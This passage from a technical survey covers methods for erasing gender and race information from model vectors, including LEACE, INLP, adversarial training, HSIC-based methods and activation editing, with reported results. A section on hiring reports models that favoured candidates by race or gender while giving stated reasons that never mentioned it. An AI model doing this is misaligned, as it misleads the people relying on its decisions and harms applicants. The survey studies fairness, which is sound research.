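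Scrubbing hardly changed Wav2Vec2's word error rate, which rose from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobooks and from 23.96% to 24.18% on the other set of recordings. HuBERT's rose more, from 2.07% to 2.90% on audiobooks and from 19.23% to 21.57% on the other set. Krishnan and colleagues call the effect slight in most cases, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on audiobooks after scrubbing.

A scrubbed model can therefore still use gender. No layer receives gender in linear form, but a layer can rebuild it from nonlinear traces and use it before the next edit. *LEACE* leaves open whether scrubbing changes behaviour as intended for narrow concepts, and whether a model trained under such edits would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

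Two later studies adapt these tools. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removed syntactic information from translation models. Word-for-word translation, which needs no syntax, got only slightly worse, so the damage from erasure can be small. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) builds the projection into the weights of a language model's feed-forward layers, so nothing has to be edited during generation. Its proof assumes that those layers approximate a least-squares solution, which real layers may not do.

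### Classifiers that use guarded vectors

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* finds that gender guarded in the vectors can still show in the predictions of a program that uses them, depending on whether the program predicts two classes or more than two.

With two classes, such as "invite" and "reject", the prediction cannot reveal gender if no linear score with a threshold can predict gender from the original vector. Someone who sees only the prediction has four ways to guess gender: always say male, always say female, say male for "invite", or say male for "reject". Each is equivalent to applying a linear score with a threshold to the original vector, so none of them can predict gender.

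The assumption is that the vectors are guarded against threshold rules, which LEACE doesn't ensure. In the one-coordinate example the means are equal, but a program that invites everyone with x > 2 invites only members of group 1. One needs a guarantee about classifier accuracy instead. If the two groups are the same size and no linear classifier can predict the group with more than 52% accuracy, then under any linear threshold rule the groups' invitation rates differ by at most four percentage points. If they differed by more, one could predict the group with more than 52% accuracy from who was invited.

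Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on 15 random pairs of professions, using BERT vectors guarded with RLACE. Classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart revealed little about gender. Those designed to reveal gender revealed somewhat more, because RLACE's protection did not carry over perfectly to new biographies.

With three classes the protection can fail completely. Let a language model choose between three words with the scores

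- "surgeon": x − 2
- "clerk": 0
- "nurse": −x − 2

and multiply all the scores by a large number, so that the highest one nearly always wins. The model then writes "surgeon" at 3, "nurse" at −3 and "clerk" at −1 and 1. Everyone in group 0 is a clerk and nobody in group 1 is. The log-odds between any two of the words still have the same average in both groups, exactly as the theorem requires. The softmax picks a winner, and that step is not linear.

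The specially built classifiers mentioned at the start, which had four to eight classes, used the same effect on real biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues trained them together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the chosen class. The pair is effectively a small neural network, so its success at predicting gender is further evidence of the nonlinear traces that any linear method leaves.

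A softmax over many outputs can make nonlinear traces of gender detectable again, which undermines a common argument for erasing gender only at the last layer. Krishnan and colleagues argue that such traces in the last layer cannot matter because every later operation in their speech recognisers is linear. But these recognisers apply a softmax over many speech symbols, just as language models do over many words.

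## Both methods when gender is correlated with the task

A gender classifier will use anything in its training data that predicts gender, including a person's profession. In the biographies used by *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022), 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. Among these nurses and surgeons, someone could guess a person's gender correctly about 89% of the time from their job alone. The classifier will therefore learn something about nursing, and a method that removes what the classifier relies on may also remove information about nursing.

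### How a gender classifier picks up profession

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a correlation between gender and the task can make both null-space projection and adversarial training fail, even under apparently ideal conditions. They call a feature of a vector a gender feature if it changes when the gender in the text changes, and treat all other features as task features. In their ideal case, the two kinds occupy separate coordinates and the gender features alone separate men from women perfectly, so a classifier could predict gender without the task features. They prove that a linear SVM still gives weight to the task features if those features also separate the genders among the examples closest to its boundary.

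For example, give each biography a profession coordinate and a gender coordinate:

- male surgeon (1, 1)
- female nurse (−1, −1)
- male nurse (−1, 3)
- female surgeon (1, −3)

The sign of the second coordinate is enough to identify gender, and a classifier that used only this coordinate would have a margin of 1. But an SVM maximises the margin, and the weights (0.71, 0.71), which count profession as much as gender, widen it to 1.41.

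INLP deletes this direction. The male surgeon and the female nurse both move to (0, 0), so the typical members of the two professions become indistinguishable. The male nurse moves to (−2, 2) and the female surgeon to (2, −2). In general, if m is the profession coordinate and g the gender coordinate, the projection replaces m with (m − g)/2. A profession classifier that used only m now depends on gender as well, and later rounds cannot undo this mixing.

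Adversarial training can fail in a similar way. An encoder that keeps some gender features can leave the adversary with exactly the same accuracy as one that drops them all, while giving the main task a wider margin. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, the encoder that keeps them also does better on the combined objective, so training favours it. The adversary's accuracy also doesn't show whether gender features remain. If profession predicts gender for 80% of people, an adversary can be 80% accurate either way.

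These proofs assume a fixed encoder and max-margin training, but the experiments do not. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on three tasks, each with a correlated attribute: detecting contradictions between sentences (negation words such as "never"), detecting mentions in tweets (gender), and predicting the sentiment of tweets (race). To get a classifier that did not use the attribute, they trained it only on examples with the same attribute value. INLP should have left this classifier's predictions unchanged, but whenever the attribute and the task were correlated, accuracy fell to the level of guessing for contradictions and below 60% for both tweet tasks.

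Stopping INLP early could make the classifier less fair. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the attribute to be removed was sentence length. When the two labels agreed for 80% of examples, accuracy started to drop in the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the projection.

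The "spuriousness score" used to test adversarial training compares a classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the correlation, such as male nurses, with the accuracy of a classifier that did not use the attribute. If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the score on the contradiction task, though not to near zero, and made no significant difference on either tweet task. It even raised the score of a contradiction classifier that had not used negation words before.

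The INLP experiments kept the task classifier frozen, which probably exaggerates the damage, because a retrained classifier can adapt to mixed coordinates. But Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer in their own tests on tweets, and the loss of accuracy still grew with the correlation. INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were uncorrelated. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of the negative ones in standard English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, while the TPR gap shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since the original classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation, which suggests it was using race.

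### The two methods on the same tweets and biographies

Kumar and colleagues also object to judging removal by whether an attacker succeeds, since a classifier may not use everything its vectors contain. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) compares the two methods directly and supports this objection. The task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with race as the protected attribute. The training tweets had the same 80% correlation, but the test tweets were balanced. All the methods worked on vectors from a frozen encoder followed by two trainable layers. One version of adversarial training used several adversaries and penalised them for having similar internal vectors, so that they would pick up different traces of race.

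The table gives the gap in percentage points for each sentiment class. The attackers are linear, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Gap, positive class | Gap, negative class | Attacker's accuracy from the vector | Attacker's accuracy from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
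| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

INLP made race much harder to recover from the vector, but adversarial training made the predictions fairer. After adversarial training, an attacker could predict race from the vector almost as well as before, yet the gap between races for positive tweets had shrunk by more than half. Adversarial training also raised accuracy, because race is a misleading clue when the test data are balanced. Han and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage partly to the frozen encoder.

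The pattern was different for biographies. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, applied both methods to frozen BERT vectors and predicted 28 professions:

| Method | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Attacker's accuracy from the vector | Attacker's accuracy from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 16.7 | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| INLP | 79.4% | 15.5 | 92.8% | 67.0% |
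| Three adversaries | 79.7% | 16.8 | 71.4% | 69.5% |

When gender was correlated with the task, the adversaries removed more gender information from the vector than INLP did, although both results varied by six or seven points between runs. Neither method narrowed the gap much, partly because the researchers chose settings that kept accuracy as close as possible to its best value. Ravfogel and colleagues accepted a larger loss of accuracy and halved the gap.

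The researchers also ran the test on just nurses and surgeons. A linear attacker could predict gender from the vectors with 92.5% accuracy after INLP and 90.0% after adversarial training. These figures are high mostly because profession alone predicts gender with about 89% accuracy. No method can go much below that while the vectors still distinguish nurses from surgeons.

The settings mattered more than the choice of method. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) retuned the methods on both data sets in *fairlib*. They reported fairness as 100 minus the gap, but the table gives the gap itself. The gap is the root mean square over the classes. The INLP figures come from a single run.

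| Method | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 38.8 | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 82.3% | 11.4 |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 10.7 | 81.7% | 9.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 81.9% | 9.4 |
| Rebalanced training data | 75.4% | 12.3 | 83.8% | 9.5 |

Combining the two gaps from the 2021 tweet experiment in the same way gives 33.8 for INLP and 22.2 for one adversary. With better tuning, the difference between the methods shrank from 11.6 points to 3.7. Adversarial training still had the smaller gap on both data sets. However, *fairlib* did not test attackers, so it doesn't show whether INLP kept its advantage in hiding race.

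The last row of the table uses neither method and instead resamples the training data to weaken the correlation between the protected attribute and the task. On biographies, this produced about the same gap as adversarial training and the highest accuracy of all. Resampling is less suitable when some groups are very small, because discarding examples is sensitive to group size and duplicating them can greatly enlarge the training set (*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, 2022). In that study, INLP did best on a small regression data set, where the deeper methods appeared to overfit.

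### Why gender cannot be guarded both overall and within professions

A proof by He and colleagues shows that if gender and profession are correlated, linearly guarding gender among all people conflicts with guarding it among people in the same profession, so tuning cannot remove this part of the problem.

Let W be the task label, with 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and let Z be gender, with 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and that each person's vector has a single coordinate, x = W − 0.6Z:

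| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0 | −0.6 |
| Nurse | 1 | 0.4 |

The women's average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2, and the men's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The averages are equal, so gender is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But among nurses, x is 0.4 for every woman and 1 for every man, and among surgeons it is −0.6 for every woman and 0 for every man. Anyone who knows a person's profession can therefore tell their gender from x without error.

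Global erasure, which ignores profession, produces exactly this kind of vector. Suppose that the average original vector for each combination of profession and gender is m + Wt + Za. Here t is the difference between the professions and a is the difference between women and men in the same profession. The overall difference between women and men is then a + 0.6t, because the share of nurses is 60 points higher among women. Mean Projection and LEACE both delete this direction, although neither trains a gender classifier. If P is the projection, P(a + 0.6t) = 0, so Pa = −0.6Pt and the averages become

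Pm + (W − 0.6Z)Pt.

The expression in brackets is x.

The proof of the conflict is short. Take any linear score of the vectors, and suppose that women and men in the same profession have the same average score: g₁ for nurses and g₀ for surgeons. The overall averages are then

- women: 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₀
- men: 0.2g₁ + 0.8g₀

and they differ by 0.6(g₁ − g₀), which is 0.6 times the task signal. Guarding gender overall requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's average no longer distinguishes nurses from surgeons. In general, the factor is

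β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0),

and the conflict disappears only if β is zero. Nonlinear erasure does not avoid it either. If a vector is completely independent of gender but still contains information about profession, it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession.

This has an odd consequence for text generators, where the log-odds of "nurse" against "surgeon" are a linear score of the context vector. Suppose these log-odds average 5 higher in contexts about nurses than in contexts about surgeons, for both women and men, and the shares are again 80% and 20%. Guarding gender overall then forces the average for women to be 3 lower than for men in the same profession, so the model would be less likely to call a female nurse a nurse than a male one.

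The theorem also explains which examples become harder to classify. The female nurse and the male surgeon are only 0.4 apart in the table of x values, compared with 1 for a nurse and a surgeon of the same gender. The male nurse and the female surgeon are 1.6 apart, but such pairs are rare. He and colleagues derive a formula for the drop in performance when scores are normally distributed with equal variance. If the example has equal numbers of women and men and the professions are two standard deviations apart, the formula predicts that the AUC for profession will fall from 0.92 to 0.79.

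### Guarding gender within each profession

The TPR gap compares women and men in the same profession, so guarding gender within professions suits it better than guarding gender overall. Adversarial training can do this by giving the adversary the true profession, as Zhang and colleagues did for predictions. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues applied the idea to the internal vector. Before the adversary receives the vector, an extra layer adds a transformation shared by all classes to one specific to the true class.

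The improvement was modest. Among settings that lost at most five points of accuracy, the fairest had a gap of 4.8 points on tweets, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary adversary. On biographies, where the groups combined gender with economic status, the gap was 36.3 points, compared with 38.0. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In *fairlib*, giving the true class to diverse adversaries reduced the gap on tweets from 9.6 to 9.1 but raised it on biographies from 9.4 to 11.0.

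For projection, He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE. It deletes the average difference between women and men within each profession, so with two professions it removes at most two directions. In the example it deletes a, the difference between women and men in the same profession, and does not try to remove the association between gender and profession. Fitting it requires labels for both gender and profession, but afterwards the same map applies to every vector, even if the person's profession is unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained each INLP classifier on a single profession.

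All the tests of this method use images rather than text. The theorem applies to vectors from any source because its proof depends only on averages, but the tests don't measure how large the effects are in a language model.

The main test was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays. The protected attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. The table gives the AUC for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

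| Classifier | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker tested on all patients scores lower than that, so the vectors would appear to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis in a standard check. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reaches an AUC of 0.771. Task-conditional LEACE protects these patients about as well as LEACE does and avoids about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss. Because it keeps the link between diagnosis and treatment, it would wrongly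 appear worse than LEACE in the check on all patients.

In theory, a linear attacker should do no better than chance within each diagnosis after task-conditional LEACE, rather than reaching 0.624. But this result holds only for the images used to fit the projection, and only about 100 of those showed a tube without a collapsed lung, very few for vectors with 768 coordinates. When He and colleagues fitted the projections to the same vectors they were protecting, the linear attacker's AUC was 0.502 and 0.483 for the two diagnoses. With ordinary LEACE it was still 0.564 and 0.530, so sampling error doesn't fully explain the information that ordinary LEACE leaves behind.

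The second test used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Among images with the same task label, attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of their advantage over chance after LEACE. Most of this remaining advantage comes from nonlinear traces rather than from the conflict in the theorem. With vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker that was also given the task label reached an AUC of only 0.579.

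Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly when the correlation was strong. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, where |β| averaged 0.23, it avoided about two thirds of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused when comparing images that differed in both attributes. In the least correlated third it did slightly worse than LEACE, and over all 85 pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The AUC of nonlinear attackers was only 0.004 to 0.009 lower against task-conditional LEACE than against the original method.

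## Methods that target nonlinear traces of gender

Linear methods make the average vectors of men and women equal, but a nonlinear attacker can use any other difference between the two groups. Full protection requires the vector to be statistically independent of gender, meaning that every vector is as likely for a man as for a woman. Training against an ideal adversary would enforce this independence, but real adversaries do not fully enforce it.

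### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Two variables are independent exactly when no bounded, continuous function of one covaries with any such function of the other. *Discussion of: Brownian Distance Covariance* (Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur, 2009) starts from this standard theorem. LEACE deals only with linear functions of the vector. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, covers a much wider range of functions. It uses a kernel, a function that rates how similar two vectors are.

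For equal numbers of men and women, HSIC reduces to a comparison of average similarities:

HSIC = (S_mm + S_ww − 2S_mw) / 8

S_mm is the average similarity between two men's vectors, S_ww between two women's, and S_mw between a man's and a woman's. If the kernel is the inner product, HSIC is zero whenever the two groups have the same mean, so it detects only linear relationships. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), HSIC is zero only if the vector and gender are independent.

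In the earlier example of linear guarding, one group had the values −1 and 1 and the other −3 and 3. With the inner product as the kernel, HSIC is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within the first group, 0.50 within the second and 0.07 between them, so HSIC is 0.12.

A network trained to lower HSIC could do so just by shrinking its vectors. Dividing the four values by ten reduces HSIC to 0.0006, though the groups are as easy to tell apart as before. The two HSIC-based methods described below therefore rescale the vectors before measuring HSIC.

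*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses the same comparison of similarities to choose a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions, not just their means. But a projection can only delete directions, so in the one-coordinate example it would have to delete the whole coordinate, whereas a nonlinear method could keep the sign, which is unrelated to the group.

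### Projection with a nonlinear classifier

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend INLP to neural networks. In each round of their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), they train a network whose score f(x) is positive for one gender and negative for the other. They then move every vector:

x ← x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score. If f is linear, the formula is the INLP projection. A network built from units that compute max(0, s) is linear within each of many small regions, and the formula projects each vector onto the boundary defined by the linear function for its region.

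For the one-coordinate example, a network could learn the score f(x) = |x| − 2. The step moves 1 and 3 to 2, and −1 and −3 to −2, so the values keep their sign but no longer reveal the group. On real data, the step can move a vector into a region where a different linear formula applies, or a new network can detect other traces of gender, so the method needs several rounds.

The table shows the results on biographies with frozen BERT vectors. The attacker is a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and the TPR gap is in percentage points.

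| Method | Accuracy on professions | TPR gap | Attacker's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.6 | 99.3% |
| INLP | 75.7% | 13.5 | 95.8% |
| RLACE | 79.8% | 13.5 | 98.6% |
| IGBP | 78.8% | 9.9 | 69.7% |

IGBP removed much more than the linear methods and did little other damage, but the remaining 69.7% accuracy is still well above the roughly 54% expected from guessing. On word vectors, a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM) reached 69.9% after IGBP and 94.4% after INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that an SVM of this kind performed no better than chance after INLP, so the result probably depends heavily on the SVM's settings. IGBP also slows down any program that uses it, because every new vector must pass through the whole series of networks.

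### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise HSIC directly. In round i, a small network turns the current vectors xᵢ into new vectors h by minimising

HSIC(h, z) − τ₁ HSIC(h, x) − τ₂ HSIC(h, xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(h, y)

where z is gender, x the original vector and y the profession. The first term removes gender, and the others reward the network for keeping information. Without profession labels, the last term drops out.

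The terms for x and xᵢ can help even when y is available. HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence, so the network can lose weak ones while keeping the total high. A pattern that is weakly related to the profession label may be more strongly related to the original vector, so including both makes the network more likely to keep it.

Each round has three steps:

1. Train the network on this loss for 25 or 30 iterations.
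2. Find the functions of h that covary most strongly with xᵢ, x and, if available, y, among those that have no covariance with gender.
3. Use the values of these functions as the vectors for the next round.

Step 2 is itself a null-space projection, applied to the features that the kernel defines instead of the vector's coordinates.

Akbari and colleagues also tried to remove gender with a single network, without repeated rounds or step 2. Accuracy on gender and professions fell at first and then oscillated, and gender was never fully erased. With a deeper version of this network, neural attackers did no better than chance, but an SVM still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. After the researchers compressed the vectors as in step 2, neural attackers did about as well as the SVM. The deeper network had therefore left gender information in the vectors, and the first neural attackers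 had missed it because they were hard to train.

For their main tests, the researchers therefore trained ten attackers after every round (three runs of a neural network and seven SVMs with different settings) and reported the highest accuracy among them. They also measured accuracy at predicting professions after each round, which gives a curve of usefulness against protection.

Reducing the attackers' accuracy takes longer as it approaches chance. For frozen BERT without profession labels, going from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. By the end, the TPR gap for BERT had fallen from 0.157 to 0.046. The best competing method left the attackers about 8 points above chance on frozen BERT vectors and 14 points above it on fine-tuned ones. The competing methods included INLP and Adversarial Scrubbing, a form of adversarial training, but not LEACE.

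Removing a protected attribute lowers task accuracy much more when the attribute is correlated with the task. In an experiment on tweets, the researchers reduced the attackers' accuracy at predicting race to 55%. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but from 72.4% to 57.8% with the same 80% correlation as in the earlier INLP tests.

Akbari and colleagues blame the skewed sample, which makes the estimate of HSIC less accurate. But independence also unavoidably limits the accuracy of predictions, because predictions from a vector that is independent of gender must satisfy demographic parity. In the earlier example, where 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, such predictions can be right for at most 70% of people if there are equal numbers of women and men, even if predictions from the original vector were always correct.

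### An autoencoder that receives gender separately

Simai and colleagues object to Obliviator's use of HSIC to preserve information. HSIC between the new and original vectors depends on the kernel and on scale, so a higher value does not necessarily mean that more information survives. They replace the HSIC terms with a direct test of whether the original vector can be rebuilt.

In their method, an encoder turns the vector x into a new vector h = e(x) with 512 coordinates. A decoder d then tries to reconstruct x from h and the person's gender z. The loss has two parts:

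L = average of ‖x − d(h, z)‖² + λ HSIC(h, z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the independence loss, with λ usually set to 5. Because the decoder already receives the gender as input, storing it in h does not improve reconstruction. Training needs gender labels but no profession labels, and it uses no adversary.

The accompanying theorem assumes that two things determine each vector, gender z and other content u, and that different combinations always give different vectors. It has three conditions:

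- the decoder reconstructs x exactly
- h is exactly independent of gender
- the other content u is independent of gender

The theorem then implies that h keeps all the information in u, and that no other vector computed from x and independent of gender can keep more information about x.

The central step of the proof is an equation that holds whenever h is independent of z:

I(x; h) = H(x | z) − H(x | h, z)

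I(x; h) is the information that h contains about x, and the two H terms are conditional entropies. The data determine H(x | z), and exact reconstruction makes H(x | h, z) zero, so I(x; h) reaches its maximum.

The one-coordinate example meets all three conditions if h is the sign. Each of the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 encodes two bits, the group and the sign. The sign is independent of the group, the decoder can rebuild the value from both, and h keeps the one bit unrelated to the group.

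The second condition alone protects against attackers, because independence means that the representation carries no information about gender. The theorem shows that no other information has to be lost.

### How close training gets to the conditions

Biographies violate the third condition because gender and profession are correlated. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that a method then cannot perfectly erase gender and perfectly preserve the other information. In a simulation, they correlated one of three content coordinates with the protected attribute. The attacker's accuracy stayed near chance even when the correlation was strong, and almost all the lost information came from that coordinate.

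Simai and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training will meet its conditions. They show that a small reconstruction error causes only a small loss of other content, provided that small changes in x do not correspond to large changes in u. But they give no similar bound on how much gender information remains when HSIC is low but not zero.

They also tested independence directly on new tweets, with race as the protected attribute. If the modified vectors had been independent of race, the test would have rejected independence in about one of 20 samples. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples from the mention task and 10 of 20 from the sentiment task. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it never rejected independence for the modified vectors but always did for the original BERT vectors. The method had therefore removed most of the dependence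 but not all of it, and the smaller samples were not large enough to reveal the rest.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but only if the vectors take a finite number of values and the distribution over those values is known. That distribution is hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Results on biographies

Simai and colleagues compared the two methods at about the same level of protection. They used neural networks with five hidden layers as attackers, trained each one three times and reported its highest accuracy. An attacker that always guessed "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges in the last column cover Obliviator with and without profession labels, and many of the figures are approximate.

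| Vectors | Attackers' accuracy on gender | Accuracy on professions, autoencoder | Accuracy on professions, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The original BERT vectors gave 80.5% accuracy on professions, so the autoencoder lost about six points and Obliviator about 20 or more. Each method's figures come from the best of five training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. The Llama vectors also still contain some gender information.

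Other attackers did no better on BERT. A network with four hidden layers reached 55.6%, an SVM 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%. These results are stronger evidence than most earlier studies offer, though an untested kind of attacker could still succeed.

The comparison included INLP but not LEACE or adversarial training, so there is no direct comparison of either 2026 method with LEACE. A nonlinear attacker reached 98.6% after RLACE, which suggests that LEACE would also do poorly, since both methods change the vectors along a single direction.

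Hiding gender better does not necessarily make a model much fairer. In another test, Simai and colleagues converted women's BERT vectors into male ones by giving the decoder the value "male". A profession classifier trained on the original vectors had a TPR gap of 0.105 on the converted ones. Simply shifting the women's vectors so that their average matched the men's gave almost the same gap, 0.109, and the same profession accuracy, 78.2%.

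### Returning the vector to a text generator

A language model can't use h directly because its later layers require vectors of a particular size and format, and h has 512 coordinates of its own. Obliviator has no decoder to convert h into that format, so someone would have to train one. Akbari and colleagues tested only classifiers, not text generation.

The autoencoder's decoder needs a gender as input alongside h. Supplying the person's true gender restores what the encoder removed. If the input is always "male", the original gender stays hidden because the output depends only on h, but the model would write about everyone as a man. Averaging the male and female reconstructions would hide gender equally well, but the average might be unlike any vector the model normally processes. Simai and colleagues did not test such an average.

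They did test text generation, but to steer it towards a chosen gender. Llama-2-7B continued biographies while the autoencoder replaced the vector just before the model's output layer with d(h, z′), where z′ is the desired gender. At the first step, words for the desired gender were more likely than words for the other in 99.2% of cases. New classifiers could still predict the original gender from the replacement vectors with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1%.

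Replacing the vector at every step damaged the text. Perplexity rose from 2.28 to 8.97, because small reconstruction errors accumulated from word to word. In a similar experiment on toxic language with Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. The text was just as bad when the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors without steering them, so reconstruction was the cause.

A gentler version keeps the original vector and adds only the difference between the two reconstructions:

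x′ = x + β [d(h, z′) − d(h, z)]

With β = 1, perplexity on the biographies was only 2.46, and none of the gender words in the generated text belonged to the original gender. Adding one fixed vector to every context, a much simpler method, did nearly as well, with a perplexity of 2.36 and 3 of 35 gender words belonging to the original gender.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover this version, because x′ still contains everything in x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This version also requires the current gender z for every context, which a user's prompt may not state. The experiments pushed all the text towards one gender, so they do not show whether a model would write more equally about men and women.

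## Editing race and gender directions in language models used for hiring

In hiring, it is easy to measure how such an edit changes a model's behaviour, because the output can be a single "yes" or "no". Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the race and gender directions of four open models as they decided which applicants to interview. Like A-INLP, their method works without retraining, but it changes the vectors at every layer, not just the last.

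### Identical résumés with different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and gave each model several versions of every résumé, which differed only in signals of race and gender such as the name and pronouns. For example, one version belonged to Tamika Williams (she/her) and another to Todd Baker (he/him). They measured bias as the gap between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fair hiring principles. Two also explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

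In this simple form the test found little bias, as earlier studies had. To make the prompts more realistic, the researchers then added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Gaps then reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with a single instruction. The bias consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. It was about as large when the researchers deleted the statements on diversity from Meta's description.

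Among the commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's details. Asking the models for their reasoning first made the gaps much smaller, but asking for only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. The models never mentioned race or gender in their stated reasons, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's identity. It said it accepted Tamika Williams because her military experience was transferable, but rejected Todd Baker partly because the same experience was not from a modern technology company.

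### Moving activations to the midpoint

The edit requires access to a model's activations, as researchers often call its internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. For each layer and each attribute, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring or lending, and average the activations for each group over all tokens. Call the two means r₁ and r₂.
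2. Take the difference r₁ − r₂, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Compute the midpoint b = (r₁·u + r₂·u)/2.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v by v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the group means have components of 4 and 2 along u. The midpoint is 3, so the edit subtracts 1.5 from an activation with a component of 4.5 and adds 2 to one with a component of 1. Every activation now has a component of 3 along u, and nothing perpendicular to u has changed. The model adds the corrections for race and gender together, so each component ends up exactly at its midpoint only if the two directions are perpendicular.

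Setting the component to zero would hide the same information, since everyone would again have the same value. But typical activations in the example lie between 2 and 4, so 0 is far outside the range that later layers normally receive. In preliminary tests, zeroing worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are exceptionally large. *GKnow* (2026) warns that even replacing activations with their mean can produce an input that never occurred in training, so using the midpoint reduces this risk but does not remove it.

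The technique is called affine concept editing because it combines a projection with a constant shift. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) proposed it to control whether a model refuses a request. The general formula can move the component to either group's mean or to any point between them.

### What the edit did to interview rates

The table gives the average gap over the four instructions, calculated from the raw results. Positive numbers favour Black or female candidates.

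| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, Meta details | Race, after edit | Gender, Meta details | Gender, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
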